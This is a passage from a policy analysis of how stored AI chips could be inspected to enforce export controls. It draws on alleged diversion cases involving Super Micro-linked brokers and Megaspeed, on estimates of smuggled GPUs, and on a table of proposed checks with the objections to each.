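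Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing its servers, including some in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. The group allegedly reused some of these replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial number stickers, then repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes.

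According to NonPro Archive's summary of the indictment, the defendants also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. The case against Liaw and Chang is unproven, and no trial has tested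 the account of the fake servers.

If that account is accurate, checking more serial numbers would not have helped, because the stickers were there to match the records. Detection depends on how often inspectors recognize a fake when they see one. With 5% of a store replaced by replicas, inspectors who recognized every replica would need 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. They would need 119 if they recognized half and about 600 if they recognized one in ten, and no sample would be large enough if they recognized none.

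A real test would have needed very few checks. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, switching on five at random would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one.

Prosecutors also say that surveillance cameras recorded the men preparing the replicas. Inspectors with their own live feed from the warehouse might have seen this before they visited. The alleged use of a "friendly" auditor is a reason for the inspectorate to choose the auditors itself, whoever pays them.

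Comparing purchases with data center capacity could have raised suspicion even earlier. According to the indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" all the servers it bought. Epoch AI puts the purchases at about 80,000 GPUs, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, they would have needed about 140 megawatts, which few companies in the region could have supplied without anyone noticing.

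### Megaspeed: chips in boxes and a gap in the count

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, according to customs data cited by Crypto News Navigator. When NVIDIA inspected Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a news report quoted by Epoch AI. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

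A US official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia in September 2024. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), officials were concerned that NVIDIA equipment there was still in boxes, because some companies show inspectors their hardware and then ship it elsewhere. They suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. NVIDIA said its own visits had found no sign of diversion, and Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws.

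In these accounts, storage is a reason for suspicion and the company does not offer it as an explanation, but it could still explain part of the 37% gap. If chips took two quarters to go from sale to operation, about 40% of those sold worldwide would not yet have been running at the end of 2025, so the gap alone is not evidence of smuggling. Amazon, which is not suspected of sending chips to China, also had new racks in warehouses.

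A declared store would make the two possibilities easy to tell apart. Fifty thousand GPUs would fill 6,250 eight-GPU servers. If Megaspeed had them in crates, it could give inspectors the address and serial numbers, and inspectors could test a few dozen. If owners don't have to say where stored chips are, outsiders can only compare import totals with what they find in data centers.

### How many chips have been smuggled

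Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods in a simulation that draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity.

One method Epoch AI uses starts with known cases of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of diverted chips, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

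The other method multiplies the estimated number of sellers in the market inside China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid that market. Its median is about 700,000 chips. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both rely on some of the same cases and news reports.

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases, or 89%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the Super Micro case, which is still in court, and the Megaspeed case, which may turn out to involve no smuggling. Epoch AI allows for that possibility by including zero in its range for Megaspeed.

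The estimated number of smuggled chips is large compared with spare pools. A 1% reserve for all the chips running at the end of 2025 would have been 160,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the smuggled total. The estimate does not measure how often smugglers use storage as an excuse. Sales records would list many of the smuggled chips under their original buyers, so a baseline built from those records would place the chips in the wrong country.

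C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 smaller shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. An inspector could easily mistake a shipment of that size for routine replacement parts.

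The Wire China describes a buyer who ordered 300 boards with 2,400 GPUs from Lenovo and falsely named a company in Thailand as the user. After US agents detained part of the order in Atlanta, the buyer turned to a network of warehouses around New York City. The buyer used them to prepare shipments rather than to explain missing chips. Inspectors who checked only foreign data centers would not have visited the warehouses.

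### What operators would object to, and what could start now

Checking stored chips is less intrusive than checking a running data center, because a new accelerator in a box holds no customer data or AI model. Failed parts are more sensitive, but an operator could keep them under seal in its own building.

Operators would still have reasonable objections. A list of storage sites would be valuable to thieves. Records of exchanges would show how often each type of chip fails, which chip makers would not want their competitors to know. Vendors would worry about who would be liable if an inspector damaged a server or left it unfit to sell as new.

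| Check | Main objection | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory log that covers stores | Reveals holdings and locations | Now, since vendors and approved foreign data centers already keep logs |
| Switching on a random sample | Handling damage and opened packaging | Now, during existing export inspections |
| Seals and cameras | Outsiders can watch the warehouse | Within months, as a trial |
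| Random return requests | Parts are away for days | In about a year, after officials set up a chip registry and secure storage |
| Release against a returned part | Extra steps during urgent repairs | As a condition of an export license, or under an agreement |
| Cap on spares | Too few spares for a bad batch | Under an agreement, once there are verified failure records |

The dates in the table are based partly on judgment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes its own methods, including the return requests, as achievable within about a year, but no system yet exists for accrediting the private auditors who would do much of the work. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls also has a small budget and outdated technology.

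Cost should not be the main obstacle to inspecting a large store. Cankaya thinks operators and governments will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the value of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Ten thousand accelerators at $40,000 each are worth $400 million. If testing one unit cost $1,000, which seems like a high estimate, 300 tests would cost $300,000, or less than 0.1% of the hardware's value. Travel to hundreds of small depots would cost far more per chip.

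Testing a few boxed servers is probably the best first check. It needs no treaty, exposes no customer's data and would defeat the deception alleged in the Super Micro case. An inventory log that covered warehouses would do more to resolve a case like Megaspeed's, because inspectors would at least know where the company claimed its uninstalled chips were.
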